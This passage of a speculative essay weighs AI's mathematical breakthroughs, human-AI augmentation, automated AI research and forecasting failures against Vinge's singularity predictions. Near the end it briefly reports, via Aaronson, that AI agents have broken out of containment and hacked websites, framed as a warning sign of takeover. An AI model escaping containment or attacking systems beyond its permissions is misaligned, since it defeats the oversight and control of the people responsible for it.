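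MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians is large, even though they had reference materials. But a journal's hardest cases come from many specialties, and a specialist would presumably do better than a generalist on some of them, so this isn't a lead over the best people. The scores also don't measure augmentation, which would require a third score for physicians working with MAI-DxO.

### The proofs

AI's strongest claim to being superhuman is in mathematics. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts 372 major results, while *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts. One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is impractical to compute even a slightly better approximation than the standard one.

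On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how closely the count of prime numbers follows a simple estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI then each released, on the same day, a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that mathematicians had treated this problem as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s. A day later, OpenAI proved that the best possible method for multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps, compared with about n³ for the school method. Aaronson had not expected any result of that kind to be much easier than P versus NP.

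Genewein and colleagues' rough guide for artificial superintelligence compares a system with a huge, coordinated team of experts using the technology of 2010. Mathematicians never formed such a team, but generations of them thought about the Riemann hypothesis, without AI until recently, and did not prove it. Alpöge and Claude proved it in about six weeks. In this one field, the results come close to meeting that standard, although Alpöge took part, and he and Claude could use mathematics from after 2010.

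It is harder to say whether the machines think better or only faster. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, called the new construction "some alien craziness". Aaronson thought almost nobody yet understood any of OpenAI's October proofs. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he also expected mathematicians to need years to absorb the Riemann proof, since they move "only at biological speeds". This resembles Vinge's idea of minds beyond our understanding.

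Much of the difficulty seems to come from bad writing, however. Moshkovitz complained about irrelevant citations and claims scattered all over the paper, and she got reasonable statements of the claims by asking GPT-6 Astra to put the pieces together. The Riemann proof first appeared as 17.4 million lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. VentureBeat reports that Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten it in about 76,000 lines, so most of the original length was unnecessary. People have also caught up with some earlier results quickly. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture from 1946 about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and, according to Quanta Magazine (2026), human mathematicians substantially improved on its result within weeks. On present evidence, then, these machines are closer to Vinge's weak superhumanity, which requires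 only speed, than to the strong kind.

### What the mathematicians added

Some of these results are more the work of augmented people than of machines. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that AI almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper in his field but could help an expert who was stuck. Aaronson reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that in May 2026 people did almost all the work on one new counterexample, though an earlier AI result had inspired them. In November the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points, and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof. The human share appears to have fallen a great deal in 14 months. But these are anecdotes about different problems, and other examples could show a less clear trend.

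The Riemann proof is the best-documented case because Alpöge described who did what. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces his account. At Alpöge's direction, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided them to the matching setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." At one step, Claude suggested repeating a construction √X times for a sum of length X. Alpöge thought that line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

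The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof alone, and that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide it. He may be right about the proof, but his inference about AGI is mistaken if AGI means a machine at the level of the median person, who could not prove the Riemann hypothesis with any amount of guidance. The need for a guide would instead be evidence that AI was not yet better than the best people.

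Neither Marcus nor Alpöge can say how large the human contribution was. Measuring it would take a second run in which the same model spent six weeks on the problem, given only its statement. A third run with a less gifted mathematician would show whether success required Alpöge in particular. Two companies proved VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, with different models and different staff, which suggests that some breakthroughs do not depend on one exceptional guide.

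A more ordinary kind of augmentation may be more widespread. VentureBeat mentions a 16-year-old in her last year of school who has solved combinatorial conjectures with an AI pipeline she runs from a laptop. Her augmentation gain is probably very large, since few people her age solve open problems without help. It is again unknown whether she adds anything to what the pipeline would find by itself. If she does, much of her contribution may be choosing which conjectures to try.

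Some human-machine pairs have done what no unaided person had managed, and Engelbart could call them superhuman within their field. But the people in those pairs have not become superhuman themselves. Without the model, Alpöge is still the exceptionally talented mathematician he was before. Drugs, embryo selection and implants have not produced anyone who would outdo him without the model.

### Mathematics as a network

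One can also credit the Riemann proof to a much larger group. Marcus points out that the proof relied on mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people built over several years. Alpöge's timeline starts on 6 October with a related result by OpenAI, his employer's rival, and ends on 16 November. One company's AI produced an idea, a mathematician at another company noticed it, a second AI developed it, and volunteers checked and shortened the proof. *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2026) describes a different effect of the same network, in which three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone because they had heard rumours of the AI proof.

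Someone who looked only at mathematics in the autumn of 2026 might well call this network superhuman by Vinge's looser standard of 2008. But most of the recent gain came from the machines, since the number of mathematicians hardly changed during the year. Mathematics also suits networks unusually well, because Lean lets strangers and machines build on one another's work without having to trust it. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but VentureBeat pointed out that somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Only AI readers had done so for Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper when it was released.

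Companies, governments and hospitals have no equivalent of Lean. Nobody has compared a network of people and AI with the best individuals across many kinds of work, so there is no evidence yet that any such network is superhuman in general.

### Is AI improving AI fast enough?

The mathematics would matter more if the same methods worked on AI research. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky argues that these methods should make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, which unfortunately includes making better AI. Marcus replies that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. AI research is in between. Researchers can measure whether a model predicts text better than the last one, but they can't verify a new training method with a proof checker, and each test takes time and expensive computing.

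Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) tested the part of AI research that depends on judgement. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and drew conclusions from the results, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Measured against the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts, it was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power. That efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. This result again concerns a machine ability, one that could be self-amplifying in Chalmers's sense because better experiments produce better models.

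The result seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding that models stick to their first attempts. But both could be true, since an AI might be good at choosing the next experiment towards a set goal and poor at noticing which findings matter. Epoch AI also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A research loop without people would have to rely on that same judgement to decide which changes to keep.

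According to the companies' own figures, AI research and development is only partly automated. Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. It also said it saw no significant speed-up in its own progress.

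These percentages don't conflict, because leading a research project is different from finishing a code change without help. Both mean that people still take part in most of the work. If Claude's 26% took no time at all and everything else went at its old pace, Anthropic's research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This calculation is crude because AI also speeds up the work that people lead. The growth in Claude's share is more striking than its current size. The odds that Claude led a given piece of work rose about 35-fold in six months. Two estimates are too few to support a forecast, but another rise of that size would bring its share to around 92% by February 2027. Neither company has said what its AI would achieve if people stopped supervising it, so the human contribution is unmeasured here too.

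METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. On its largely software tasks, this length now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. This growth is extremely fast, but in an intelligence explosion the doubling time would itself shrink.

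The one sign of that is in METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), which uses OpenAI's records of how badly its base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. The error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. This is real acceleration in something AI developers care about. It would be evidence of an intelligence explosion if AI systems doing research had caused it, but bigger computers and human ideas could also have contributed.

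People inside the companies seem unsure. In October Google DeepMind attributed an unusually good model to more computing power and investment. On 29 November its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Aaronson wrote, also in November, that many of the smartest people he knew expected recursive self-improvement in 12 to 18 months, so they evidently did not think it had properly started. The evidence suggests that the loop exists and is getting tighter, but nobody has shown that it can keep itself going.

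### How wrong the forecasts were

If the singularity is the point at which prediction fails, the Riemann hypothesis is the best evidence for it. In January, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt placed AI at "about the level of a contest problem", and by May that was out of date. In July the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. On 12 August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that Claude had made progress on a related question but couldn't prove the hypothesis itself. A week before the announcement, the Metaculus forecast was still 2035. Claude did no better when asked for the chance of a proof within 40 days, answering 0.05% and describing anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated.

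Prediction markets then moved the other way. The price of a bet that somebody will settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. Mowshowitz considers this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low. Such a large move on one piece of news suggests that the traders had no settled view.

In all these mistakes except possibly the last, people expected progress to be slower than it was. A forecaster who noticed this could predict earlier dates, but that would not help if the future had become unpredictable in principle. On the evening before the announcement, someone at dinner asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he told them not to be sure of such things any more. He needed only to have followed the previous two months to give a better forecast than the one on Metaculus.

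Mathematicians had also guessed many of the answers, though not when they would be found. Moshkovitz never doubted that the Unique Games Conjecture was true. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers in 2009, and an AI proved it in November (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). Mathematicians were wrong about other answers, such as how many steps it takes to multiply matrices. Many of Aaronson's colleagues had been extremely confident that it takes about n² steps, not n^2.25.

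The longest-range predictions have held up surprisingly well. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalls that twenty years ago even his sceptical colleagues would have said the warning signs of an AI takeover were agents that break out of containment and hack websites, followed by AI that solves major mathematical problems. Both have happened. He is impatient with people who once said these would be the time to panic and now ask for a different sign. Sandberg's prediction horizon is therefore close, perhaps only weeks away, for the timing of particular breakthroughs, but the broad course of events was foreseeable decades in advance.

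### Vinge's window

In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005 by any definition that requires superhuman minds. Four years remain until the end of 2030, and the definitions differ in how much still has to happen by then.

Median-level AGI seems to have arrived within Vinge's window, but he forecast greater-than-human intelligence, so it doesn't fulfil his forecast. If AGI across the full range of tasks takes the full four years that Hassabis suggested in May 2026, it will arrive in spring 2030, about seven months before the window closes. That might be enough time to get from human-level machines to superhuman ones, given how far machines already surpass people in some fields, but Chalmers allowed decades for the same step.

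METR's trend points to an earlier date. If the length of task that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 10,000-fold by the end of 2030. Public models, which now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, would then reach roughly 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. A machine that could do that reliably in every field would be superhuman on almost any definition. But the trend covers mostly software, and it counts a task as within reach if the model succeeds half the time. Even if it continues to 2030, machines could still be worse than a good employee at some kinds of work.

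An intelligence explosion could also fall inside the window, and if Aaronson's acquaintances are right, it will start by the middle of 2028. But its result could come later, because the slower loops, which depend on new chips and factories, could easily run past 2030 even if the software loop did not.

Vinge's human routes have the least chance of meeting his 2030 deadline. A child conceived in January 2027 after embryo selection will be only three when 2030 ends. Kurzweil's merger of brains with distant computers is not due until 2045. Today's implants let users move a cursor, but they would have to improve users' reasoning before the decade ends. Vinge's route through intimate interfaces is an exception if using a very capable AI through a keyboard counts as intimate. Alpöge and Claude may already have completed that route for one problem. If the next model can solve such problems without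 Alpöge, later cases will count as AI, and the human route will have been available only briefly.
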